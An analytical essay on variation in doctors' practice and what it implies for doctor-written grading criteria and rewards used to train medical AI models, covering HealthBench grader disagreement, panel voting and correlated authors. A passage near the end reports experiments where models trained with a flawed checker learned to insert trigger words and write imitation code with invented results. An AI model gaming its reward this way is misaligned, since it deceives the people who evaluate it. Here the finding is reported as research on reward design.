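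Doctors' ratings of a procedure also vary with their specialty. Fitch and colleagues report that doctors who perform a procedure rate it highest, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors. A panel's median rating can hide these differences. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, studied ratings for repairing a swollen main artery in the abdomen. The mixed panel's verdicts differed markedly from the guidelines of vascular surgeons' societies, but the vascular surgeons on the panel mostly agreed with those guidelines.

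Experts on one panel can also differ in stable ways. Nine doctors rated the use of angiography after a heart attack in 890 scenarios. They differed in how high they scored overall, which is level noise, and in how much weight they gave particular clinical facts, which produces pattern noise.

The ratings are still informative. Ayanian (1998) compared an expert panel's ratings with those of 1,058 practicing doctors in five American states. The two groups' median ratings were within one point of each other for 17 of 20 indications. But in uncomplicated cases, doctors at hospitals that offered bypass surgery and angioplasty rated angiography as more appropriate than other doctors did.

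Panel ratings have also agreed fairly well with later evidence. Fitch and colleagues describe a panel that rated neck-artery surgery in 1984, when only one randomized trial existed. Over the next 14 years, six more trials confirmed its ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. Those indications covered about 30 percent of the operations surgeons were performing, so the other 70 percent still depended on the panel's judgment.

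### Showing doctors their own rates

In an audit, experts judge which decisions were wrong. Researchers running feedback studies avoid that judgment by giving doctors information and seeing whether they change their minds. In the 1970s, Wennberg's team showed Vermont's doctors how tonsillectomy rates differed between their areas, and the operation became less common.

Some doctors had defended the differences in tonsillectomy rates as inevitable when nobody knew the right rate. According to Mahar, Wennberg replied in *Pediatrics* in 1977 that this uncertainty might explain past differences but could not justify letting them continue, partly because uncertainty cost so much. The Incidental Economist's *What the Reduction in Tonsillectomies Teaches Us About Medicine* gives Wennberg's data much of the credit for the operation's long decline.

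Doctors learned nothing new from the feedback about which children benefit from surgery. If they operated less after seeing a table of rates, many of them probably had no firm reason for their earlier rate. But the Vermont study had no comparison group, and tonsillectomy was becoming less common elsewhere too, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the feedback caused.

In a better-controlled test, internists at a health maintenance organization, a prepaid medical plan, received confidential reports for 16 weeks comparing their use of 12 common blood tests and X-rays with their colleagues' use. Total use fell by 14.2 percent, but the coefficient of variation between doctors fell by only 8.3 percent of its initial value, and the change was inconsistent from test to test. Telling doctors how often their tests came back abnormal, or teaching them about specific tests, narrowed the differences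 even less.

So the internists ordered fewer tests but still differed nearly as much in relative terms. Randomized trials of feedback in other settings have also generally found modest effects, often a change of a few percentage points in the share of patients who get the recommended care.

Feedback can also lead doctors to converge on the wrong rate. A surgeon who learns that colleagues operate half as often may cut back to avoid standing out, even if those colleagues are denying patients a useful operation. Convergence is evidence that the earlier difference was poorly justified, but it doesn't show that the new rate is better.

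### Informing patients

For preference-sensitive care, the more direct test is to inform the patients. In the clearest example, prostate surgery fell 40 percent after men in Denver and Seattle received a decision aid. Randomized trials comparing decision aids with usual care for various other choices have found that informed patients tend to choose major elective surgery somewhat less often, though not for every operation.

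Suppose surgeons in one town operate on 60 of every 100 men with a certain prostate problem, and surgeons in another town operate on 20. Both towns then give every man a good decision aid, and the rates become 35 and 25. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 10. The 30 points that disappeared can't have reflected what informed men wanted, so that part of the variation was unwarranted. The remaining 10 points may be legitimate, for example if the men in the first town are more bothered by their symptoms or less afraid of the side effects.

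This argument establishes only a possibility. The first town's surgeons might still be steering undecided men toward surgery, or its men might be sicker. The decision aid can also influence the choice, since someone had to decide which harms to describe and how vividly. If one enthusiastic surgeon wrote the aid, it could bring both towns to 50 percent, and their agreement would mean very little.

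Informing patients can also create variation where there was none. If surgeons in two towns each operate on 30 percent of men, but informed men would choose surgery 20 percent of the time in one town and 40 percent in the other, then the equal rates were a mistake. Trials usually miss this because they measure whether the average choice changes, not whether doctors or regions become more alike.

### Why there is no agreed figure for mistaken variation

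The share of practice variation that is illegitimate depends on who sets the standard, even for a single procedure, so no study yields one agreed percentage. By the panel's criteria, inappropriate angiograms made up about a fifth of the gap between Chassin's high-use and low-use areas. Shekelle's results suggest that another panel could have found twice as much inappropriate use in both areas, which would have raised the share to about two-fifths. If a panel had found half as much, the share would have been about a tenth.

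The conclusion that inappropriate use doesn't explain most of the gap is more certain than any of these figures. Even by the strictest of the three panels' ratings, removing every inappropriate angiogram would leave the high-use area with about twice as many as the low-use area. But an audit can't show whether the remaining gap is legitimate, because the record would seldom reveal whether a patient who had an appropriate but optional angiogram would have refused it after hearing the odds. The 40 percent fall in prostate surgery measures this kind of error, treatment that an informed patient would have refused. An audit could miss it completely, so the two kinds of estimate can't simply be averaged or added.

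Neither design helps much with supply-sensitive care. A panel would have little evidence for judging whether a man with worsening heart failure should go to the hospital or stay at home, and a decision aid could not give him the odds because nobody has measured them.

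## Doctors grading AI answers and supplying training data

AI developers ask doctors to judge whether a language model's answers to health questions are good enough, and use the judgments to test and train models. These judgments resemble a reward written by one expert more closely than anything doctors do in a clinic does. The largest analysis of them found that it hardly matters which doctor does the grading, which seems at first to contradict much of the research on practice variation.

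### Sixty thousand judgments in HealthBench

HealthBench is a large dataset for evaluating medical AI. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes the part in which doctors judged whether an AI model's answer in a conversation about health met a single criterion. The data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 doctors on 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, answer and criterion. The 34 criteria, known as consensus criteria, each applied to many conversations. Doctors disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases.

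To find out where the variation came from, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a mixed model, which divides the variance of the judgments among several sources:

judgment = overall average + doctor effect + criterion effect + remainder

The doctor effect is how lenient a doctor is compared with other doctors, across everything that doctor grades. The criterion effect is how easy a criterion is to meet.

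| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the doctor's 2.4 percent as level noise and the 81.8 percent as pattern noise and occasion noise combined. The second figure is too high because the model has no term for the individual case. Suppose one AI answer lists the warning signs that a criterion requires and another leaves them out. Even if two doctors agree completely about both answers, the difference between the answers is still included in the 81.8 percent.

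The disagreement rate gives a better estimate. Two doctors grading the same case disagree about 22 percent of the time, and for yes-or-no judgments the variance due to disagreement is half that rate:

variance due to disagreement = 0.22 ÷ 2 = 0.11
share of all variance = 0.11 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 61 percent
share of disagreement due to doctors' strictness = 0.0043 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 4 percent

About 61 percent of the variance is disagreement between doctors, and the rest is variance where doctors agree on how the cases differ. The main conclusion still holds, because doctors' overall strictness explains only about 4 percent of their disagreement.

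Doctors seem to differ more in how they read particular criteria than in how strict they are overall. Borgohain and Mariathas report that when they allowed each doctor a separate leniency for each criterion, the criterion's share of the variance split in half. That suggests about 8 percent of the variance comes from differences of this kind, for example when one doctor is generous about whether an answer asked enough questions but strict about whether it recommended emergency care. This pattern noise is about three times as large as the differences in overall strictness.

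Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Leaving out the votes of seven outlying doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Doctors grading within their own specialty disagreed as often as others, though the researchers had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases they graded. A program that tried to predict disagreement from the full text of each case did no better than chance.

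### Missing context and medical ambiguity

The most useful clue came from labels that other doctors had agreed on for 711 of the conversations. These labels distinguish uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as that caused by a missing detail or an ambiguous phrase, from uncertainty in medicine itself.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
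|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of disagreement are the share of cases with disagreement divided by the share without. They were about 0.15 where nothing was uncertain and 0.39 where context was missing, which is 2.55 times as high. Genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect.

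Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these labels explain only about 3 percent of the variation in disagreement. The labels are therefore poor predictors of which cases doctors will disagree about. But if doctors disagreed about the incomplete conversations as rarely as about the others, disagreement across all these cases would fall from about 19 percent to 13 percent, or by almost a third.

This assumes that the missing details cause the extra disagreement, but the criteria could be the cause instead. The group of criteria about seeking context had the highest disagreement, at 30 percent, and they probably apply more often to conversations that lack context. A firmer test would add the missing details to the same conversations and have doctors grade them again.

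If a criterion requires the answer to admit that experts disagree about a treatment, a doctor who favors the treatment and a doctor who opposes it can both see whether the answer does so. The result for medical ambiguity therefore doesn't mean that doctors agree about what to do when the evidence is unclear.

### Why the graders look so alike

The low figure for doctors conflicts less with the research on practice than it appears to. In the Utah study of sepsis, doctors also accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in individual patients' waits, yet the slowest doctors took much longer on average than the fastest. When doctors in training answered vignettes, level noise made up about 8 percent of their disagreement about a typical case, compared with 4 percent here.

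A variance of 0.0043 is a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. The average doctor in the model marks 24 percent of criteria as not met. If strictness follows a bell curve, a doctor at the 90th percentile would mark about 33 percent as not met, and a doctor at the 10th percentile about 16 percent. Primary care doctors within a region also differ about twofold in how many low-value services they provide. Some of the difference between graders may be due to the cases each doctor happened to grade.

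The more important reason is that HealthBench gave its graders the criteria. One cardiologist might admit the man with swollen ankles and another might treat him at home, but both can see that an answer telling him to phone his clinic doesn't advise going to the hospital, so both would mark that criterion as not met. They disagree about whether advice to go to the hospital deserves five points, and HealthBench's graders did not have to decide that. The graders also had no beds to fill or colleagues to fit in with. The study therefore provides little evidence about which criteria each doctor would have written.

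Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, come closer to measuring that. They studied an AI tool that writes medical notes from recorded visits, and had two clinicians independently write a rubric for each of 823 cases. A language model then used each rubric to score the same ten notes. The researchers compared the two resulting rankings with Kendall's tau:

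tau = share of pairs of notes ranked in the same order − share ranked in opposite orders

In the later experiments, tau between the two clinicians' rubrics ranged from 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.40 means the rubrics agreed on which of two notes was better 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random rankings.

By then the tool had improved so much that the median note scored about 95 percent. This left only small differences to rank, which probably lowered agreement. Other features of the study probably raised it. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and another on not repeating the chart, and clinicians could start from a ready-made draft. Recording what was said in a visit also leaves less room for differences in practice style than choosing a treatment does. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool.

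The same study shows that clinicians can struggle to write criteria that capture their own preferences. Before writing a rubric, each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if it scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, though some of the others may have been early drafts.

Agreement also depends on how much judgment the question leaves to the grader. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84 percent of the time, with an average kappa of 0.61. The kappa for HealthBench, calculated from its disagreement and pass rates, is about 0.38.

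Three psychiatrists agreed much less when they rated the quality and safety of 360 AI answers about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave them a shared rubric with eight five-point scales. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm, where one might expect the clearest standards, and least about answers on attention deficit disorder.

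These psychiatrists also differed in stable ways, with ratings up to 1.69 points apart. In interviews, one put the most emphasis on safety, another on keeping the person engaged, and the third on the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the ratings would blend coherent but incompatible philosophies. That is plausible, but three people are too few to show how widely psychiatrists in general differ, and people can find principled reasons for ratings they have already given. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently.

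### Whether a doctor would give the same grade twice

HealthBench has the same gap. No doctor graded a case twice, so the data can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Exactly two doctors graded 94 percent of the cases, so when they disagree, it's unclear whether one holds an unusual view or the profession is evenly split. A yes-or-no answer also hides whether a doctor was sure or nearly chose the other option.

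Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could make up 20 to 40 percent of their remainder. They base this on a study in which pathologists who reread the same breast biopsies repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53 percent of the time. Since atypia is unusually hard to diagnose, their estimate is little more than a guess.

There is little research on this question. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, screened about 2,000 search results and found 14 relevant studies. They judged that eight showed level noise, seven showed pattern noise, and three of those seven also showed occasion noise. None of the 14 used the concept of noise, so the reviewers classified the studies themselves, and some of their classifications are debatable. In one study, some critical care doctors ordered many interventions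 and others few, regardless of the case. The reviewers call this pattern noise, but by their own definitions it is level noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the review to support the claim that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise, but a count of studies showing each type can't establish which is larger.

In one of the 14 studies, a survey Ira Rutkow published in 1982, surgeons said whether they would operate in 19 test cases, then answered the same questions again later. Dlugos and colleagues report how many answers changed.

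| Answers that reversed | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 2 |
| 10 to 19% | 5 |
| 20 to 29% | 8 |
| 30 to 39% | 3 |
| Over 40% | 1 |

If we take the middle of each range, surgeons reversed themselves about 23 percent of the time. The review also gives ranges for how many surgeons agreed on each case, which imply that two different surgeons would have disagreed about 32 percent of the time. If both figures are roughly right, about 70 percent (23 ÷ 32) of the disagreement between surgeons was occasion noise.

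That is a crude estimate from one old survey. Some surgeons may have changed their minds for good reasons between the two rounds, and the test cases were contentious. On nearly all the control cases, more than 95 percent of surgeons agreed. Still, the estimate suggests that occasion noise could be much larger than Borgohain and Mariathas suppose. If so, a good part of the disagreement between two doctors' grades would also appear if one doctor graded the same answer twice.

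### Models that stay certain when doctors split

Language models reverse themselves far less often. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas in which two medically reasonable recommendations serve different values. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily to protect them from harm and respecting the patient's wish to leave. The researchers put each dilemma once to 25 American physicians and ten times to each of 12 language models.

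The physicians often split. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70 percent of them. The researchers measured the split with entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same option and 1 when the choice is even. With *p* as the share choosing one option:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The median for the physicians was 0.855, the value when 18 physicians choose one option and 7 choose the other. The median was zero for 11 of the 12 models, meaning that each of the 11 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

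Forcing the models to choose does not fully explain this consistency, because they still recommended one option about 99 percent of the time when the researchers removed the instruction to do so. Rewording a case changed fewer than 9 percent of decisions, repeating the original changed 3 percent, and reversing the values at stake changed 23 percent. The models usually mentioned the values on both sides before they chose, so a patient might read a balanced discussion without learning that many doctors would have advised the opposite.

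The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because it sets one model's repeated answers against single answers from 25 physicians. A physician asked ten times might have been consistent too, and the models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did. However, a patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can see another doctor, while a single model may give the same advice to millions of people.

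Chandak and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to four values: patients' autonomy, benefit, avoiding harm, and justice. The weights for eight of the 12 models fell within the range of individual physicians. The other four models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.2, gave autonomy only 6 to 13 percent of the weight, compared with 44 percent for the physicians as a group. These weights are less reliable than the results on consistency, because when other physicians relabeled which values each option served, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the models. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, and newer models have replaced some of the models studied.

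### Training on one consultant's labels

An older experiment directly tested what happens when a model learns from one doctor. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from 11 intensive care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 patient snapshots from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and oxygen level. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. The models were random forests, which combine many simple decision trees, rather than language models.

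They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another dataset. The models agreed poorly, with an average kappa of 0.255 between pairs and a range from about zero to 0.48. One pair shows how a doctor's habits carry over:

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots the consultant rated C | 2 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Snapshots the consultant rated E | 6 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| New records the model rated C | 1.4% | 12.5% |
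| New records the model rated E | 11.2% | 1.5% |

The model trained on Consultant 2's ratings rated new patients as severely unstable about seven times as often as the model trained on Consultant 8's. Each model had reproduced its own consultant's ratings fairly well, so a developer who checked it against those ratings would have found little wrong.

Part of the disagreement between models probably came from errors in learning rather than from the consultants, because sixty examples are very few and some of the models reproduced their own consultant's ratings badly.

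Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested whether combining the consultants' ratings would help. They scored each model on whether it gave an A to patients who left intensive care alive within the hour and an E to patients who died. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.25, where 1 is perfect. One trained on the majority vote of only the consultants whose ratings were easiest for a model to reproduce scored 0.44. They recommend screening experts in this way before combining their ratings.

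This seems reasonable for removing careless labels, but it selects doctors for being predictable. It might reject a consultant who weighs the measurements in subtle ways, even though one who follows a single crude rule would pass easily. The advantage also nearly disappeared in one of the tests that used several hours of data per patient. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, which is different from predicting whether they will leave or die within the hour.

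### Records that mix several practice styles

Developers can also skip the labeling and use doctors' recorded decisions. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*, used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Their model requests facts about a patient and then recommends a first treatment. A second model compares the result with what the patient's own oncologist decided and wrote, and gives up to five points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning. Chen and colleagues chose this instead of rewarding agreement with guidelines because good doctors often have reasons to depart from them.

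Training with GRPO and a variant of it raised a small open model's score on this measure from 0.34 to as high as 0.61. GPT-5.2 scored 0.51 without special training.

The researchers also had four oncologists do the same task for 34 of the patients.

| | Overall score | Treatment choice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Four oncologists | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| Best trained model | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.54 | 3.0 |

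The trained model's lead over the oncologists doesn't show that it chose better treatments, because the score measures agreement with the doctor who treated the patient, and the model had practiced on 665 patients from the same hospital. Judged against other specialists' decisions, the oncologists scored 2.9, well short of full marks, even though the scoring gave substantial credit for clinically equivalent treatments. Some of the shortfall was probably due to the setup, which limited them to five rounds of questions and sometimes returned the wrong item from the record.

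Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such records may mix several "clinician practice phenotypes", their term for something close to practice styles. They compared the three oncologists with the most patients in the test set, for whom the trained model's average scores were 0.63, 0.55 and 0.64. Each oncologist had different patients, so the differences may have nothing to do with style.

Suppose an AI is trained on a mixture of oncologists' choices. For one kind of patient, 60 percent of oncologists choose treatment X and 40 percent choose treatment Y, and the record doesn't give their reasons. A recommendation gets five points if it matches the treating doctor's choice and three if it is the other reasonable option.

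always recommend X: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2
always recommend Y: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8
recommend X 60 percent of the time: 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.04

Always recommending X earns the highest reward, so training would push the model toward recommending the majority's treatment for every such patient, even though doctors are split. This could help explain the consistency that Chandak and colleagues observed, though they did not test its cause.

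*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes treatment rules based on what most clinicians in the records did, partly to reduce unwarranted variation, and notes that such rules may not be the best ones. They would make care more uniform, but if most surgeons in the records operate too often, a model that copies the majority will recommend surgery too often, and patients will lose the chance of finding a surgeon who operates less. For preference-sensitive care, the majority's choice is the wrong target even when every doctor in the records was competent.

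### When clinicians override the AI

Once an AI system is in use, it produces another kind of data whenever a clinician rejects its advice. Overrides are common. For drug alerts, published rates range from 46 to 96 percent. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that developers should treat these overrides as expert preferences and train on them, but only after working out why each one happened. They distinguish five reasons:

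- The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't.
- The clinician has the same information and disagrees.
- The clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act.
- A local protocol requires something else.
- The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

Only the second is a clear medical disagreement. The main example is a patient with heart failure for whom guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of hospitalization. An experienced internist might reject the drug because of a worrying blood test result. A nurse practitioner who has never prescribed it might refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. A clinic that earns a fee for every visit also has less reason to avoid the referral.

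If the training data treat all overrides alike, a good recommendation can disappear. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the drug because they are unsure how to manage it, and the 15 most skilled accept it. A simple count is 70 percent against the drug, so the model learns to recommend referral. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the area, in simplified form:

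weight = base weight + extra weight × estimated skill

With a base weight of 0.1, an extra weight of 1, and skill scores of 0.2 for the unsure clinicians and 0.9 for the others, each override has a weight of 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.3 and each acceptance has a weight of 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.0. The 35 overrides total 10.5 and the 15 acceptances total 15, so the model now learns to recommend the drug.

Skill is hard to estimate in this scheme. A clinician gets a high skill score when the current reward model predicts their decisions well, so a doctor who disagrees with the model for good reasons would look unskilled and lose influence. Singh and colleagues recognize that this is circular and propose checking the result against patient outcomes. That check would have the same problem as the comparisons of high- and low-spending regions, because patients whose doctors override the system may be sicker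 to begin with.

Weighting by skill can also make the model adopt a local custom faster than it would with equal weights, if the most skilled clinicians all trained in the same region or work in the same organization. Singh and colleagues call this amplification bias. Research on cardiologists who move suggests that the risk is real, since even experienced specialists quickly take on much of the local style.

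The proposal comes from a company that works with clinics, and its numbers are illustrations, not results. Singh and colleagues argue convincingly that an override reflects the clinician's skill and workplace as well as medical judgment. They also point out that if a system wrongly stopped recommending a drug, the mistake would be hard to notice, because clinicians could no longer accept or override that recommendation and so would produce no new data about it. They therefore suggest that developers keep testing some of the recommendations the model has learned to rank low.

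## What the spread implies for a reward written by one expert

When one doctor writes all the criteria for a medical AI model, the training data don't show how another doctor would have written them. The developer can check whether the model has learned the criteria, but the model could pass that check even if most doctors would object to what it learned. Research on practice variation gives some idea of how much other doctors' criteria might differ.

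### How a style becomes a bias

Suppose we rate every criterion by how much care it favors, from watching and waiting at one end to immediate admission at the other. For one author and one question, the rating has four parts:

criterion = shared standard + author's style + author's judgment of this case + chance

The shared standard is what doctors would ask for on average. The other three parts, level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise, each average zero across the profession. They measure how far an author is from other doctors, not from the truth, because the shared standard can itself be wrong.

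If 100 cardiologists treat a city's heart patients, their differences in style largely cancel out in the city's totals, but a model that has learned one cardiologist's style applies it to every user.

The vignette survey of doctors in training gives a sense of scale. Level noise made up about 8 percent of their disagreement about a typical case, so if the total variance is 1, style contributes 0.08 and everything else 0.92. Now suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions with one criterion each. The variance of its average intensity around the profession's average is:

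one author: 0.08 + 0.92 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.081 (standard deviation 0.28)
100 authors with 10 questions each: 0.08 ÷ 100 + 0.92 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.0017 (standard deviation 0.04)

The single author's dataset will typically be about seven times as far from the average as the shared one. Style is a small part of the disagreement about any one question, but it accounts for nearly all of the single author's departure from the average because the other sources of disagreement cancel out over many questions. Adding questions won't help, since the standard deviation would still be 0.28 with 100,000 of them. So although Borgohain and Mariathas found a small doctor effect among graders, 2.4 percent of the variance, that doesn't mean a single author's dataset will be close to the average.

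The calculation is generous to the single author because it assumes that judgments of particular cases differ unpredictably from one question to the next. But a cardiologist who always wants to admit people who live alone will write that preference into every question about such a patient, and the model can learn this habit too.

If the author writes one general principle that applies to thousands of questions, anything the author happens to forget will also be missing from all of them. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how much such chance differences can matter, though it concerns computer code and rubrics written by a language model. The model wrote three rubrics for each task from the same instructions. On average, the three had almost the same number of criteria and divided the points among broad topics in almost the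 same way. Yet scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as they did when a judge graded it repeatedly with one rubric. A developer who tests consistency only by running the judge again would miss most of this variation.

### When many authors each write a few items

With many authors, training favors the majority's choice, as it does with the mixed records of oncologists' decisions, so the effect on the model's style is closer to a vote than to an average. It also depends on mixing the authors across topics. If cardiologists write all the heart questions and family doctors write the rest, the model can learn each specialty's style in its own field.

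Experiments with faulty rewards support the distinction between scattered departures and repeated ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with a deliberately damaged checker. When the checker made a moderate number of random errors, training slowed but reached a similar final accuracy. When it accepted any answer containing a certain word, the models learned to use that word. If the word was "Certainly," they put it at the start of mostly correct answers and stopped improving too early. If it was "python," they wrote imitation code with invented results.

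*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracy of 85.6 percent with a sound checker, 64.3 percent when "Certainly" triggered false credit, and 0.6 percent when "python" did. It also reports that training did not lead the model to exploit a trigger that earned false credit only half the time.

If an author gives points whenever an answer suggests a stress test, that suggestion becomes something like a trigger word. If only some of many authors have this habit, suggesting the test earns points less reliably. The comparison with arithmetic is loose, because arithmetic has right answers and a preference for stress tests may be reasonable. Tolerance of random errors also has limits. In one study in the survey, a model scored 72 percent on math problems after training with the rewards reversed for 40 percent of questions, compared with 76 percent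 without reversals. Another model collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30 percent.

### Panels of three, five and twenty-five cardiologists

The cardiologist survey shows what a vote would do. Suppose a developer draws authors at random and independently, each writes criteria that match their survey answers, and the panel adopts whatever the majority supports. If a share *p* of cardiologists holds a view, the chance that it wins in a panel of three is:

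*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For the 26 percent of cardiologists whom Cutler and colleagues called cowboys, this is 0.018 + 0.150, or about 17 percent. The table gives the same calculation for larger panels and for two other answers about Patient B, the 75-year-old with the most severe kind of heart failure.

| | One author | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 | All 3 agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
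| Is a cowboy | 26% | 17% | 11% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Would usually recommend a defibrillator | 62% | 68% | 72% | 89% | 24% |
| Would usually discuss palliative care | 29% | 20% | 15% | 1% | 2% |

A panel can outvote cowboys because they are a minority. But it is more likely than a single expert to be wrong about the defibrillator, which most of the cardiologists favored against their guideline. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, if voters decide independently, a larger panel is more likely to be right when each voter is right more than half the time, and more likely to be wrong when each is right less than half the time. Judged by the guideline, only 38 percent of the cardiologists were right about the defibrillator.

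The last row is just as worrying, because a panel of five would require the recommended conversation about palliative care only 15 percent of the time. Panels remove unusual views even when they are correct. Requiring unanimity keeps the defibrillator out of most rubrics and the conversation about palliative care out of nearly all of them.

The same thing happens if many cardiologists each contribute a few questions and the developer never holds a vote. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by a factor called J:

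J = 1 − share of wrong answers that earn credit − share of right answers that don't

If the guideline is correct to advise against the defibrillator, an author who favors the device credits wrong answers and denies credit to right ones. The share of wrong answers credited and the share of right answers denied credit therefore both equal the proportion of such authors. If that proportion were 26 percent, J would be 0.48, and the model would learn the right answer about half as fast as it would from a reward without errors. At 62 percent, J is −0.24, and training pushes the model toward the wrong answer.

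These figures are based on the assumption that a cardiologist who would usually implant a defibrillator would also reward an AI for recommending one. Some might look up the guideline while writing the reward and change their minds.

### Authors who resemble one another

The table also assumes that the authors are independent, but doctors who work in the same place tend to share habits. With *n* authors whose styles have an average correlation of ρ, the effective size of the panel is:

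*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten authors and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1, the effective size is 10 ÷ 1.9, or about 5, so their average is only as stable as the average of about five independent authors. Adding more similar authors can't raise the effective size above 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 in this case.

A correlation of 0.1 is plausible for some habits of doctors in the same region. In Cutler and colleagues' data, the standard deviation between regions was 22 percentage points for the share of cardiologists who wanted to see a stable patient too often. With about 5.6 cardiologists per region, chance alone would produce about 17 points. The difference implies a correlation of roughly 0.11 within a region. The correlation for being a "cowboy" was only about 0.05, which would make ten doctors from one region count as about seven independent doctors. Ten doctors from one hospital would probably be more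 alike, since cardiologists who move adopt much of the local style within a year.

Recruiting experts from different regions and kinds of hospitals is therefore better than recruiting more people from one. Balancing a panel by age or academic rank would do little to vary its members' practice styles, because these characteristics barely predict style. Giving candidates a couple of dozen vignettes would reveal more about those styles.

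Language models are much more alike than doctors seem to be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent votes, compared with 5.8 for human annotators on the same task. Adding more similar models would not raise the count above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together.

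Effective size measures how well a panel represents the people it came from. If cardiologists everywhere learned the same mistaken rule, a panel of perfectly independent members would still reproduce it.

### Criteria for each category of care

Voting can't correct an error that the voters share, so a developer needs some basis for criteria besides what doctors prefer. Each of the three categories of care suggests a different basis.

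For effective care, the developer can fix the criterion in advance. Trials or a strong guideline determine what it requires, and the author checks who is eligible and lists the exceptions. A reply about a heart attack should earn points for recommending aspirin, whatever the author's practice style, unless the patient has a reason to avoid it. The same approach covers care that the evidence weighs against. Under the guideline in force when the survey went out, a rubric for Patient B would have penalized recommending a defibrillator. Each criterion should include the date of its source, because guidelines change.

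For preference-sensitive care, the rubric should reward finding out what the patient wants. For the woman with early-stage breast cancer, a reply can earn points for describing both lumpectomy and mastectomy, giving the survival figures and main drawbacks of each, and asking what matters most to her. It should lose points for leaving out either operation. A reply shouldn't earn points just for recommending one operation over the other, but if she has already said she wants to keep her breast, the rubric can reward advice that fits that preference. Two surgeons with opposite preferences could both accept these criteria. They might still describe the drawbacks differently, so it would be safer to take the wording from a tested decision aid than from either of them.

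For supply-sensitive care, the rubric should avoid rewarding intensity of care. In the rubric for the man with swollen ankles, the five points for advising him to go to hospital can instead reward what that advice has in common with advising him to phone his clinic.

| Criterion | Points | A: hospital today | B: phone clinic today | C: double pills alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets him assessed by a clinician the same day | +5 | yes | yes | no |
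| Lists warning signs that call for an ambulance | +3 | yes | yes | yes |
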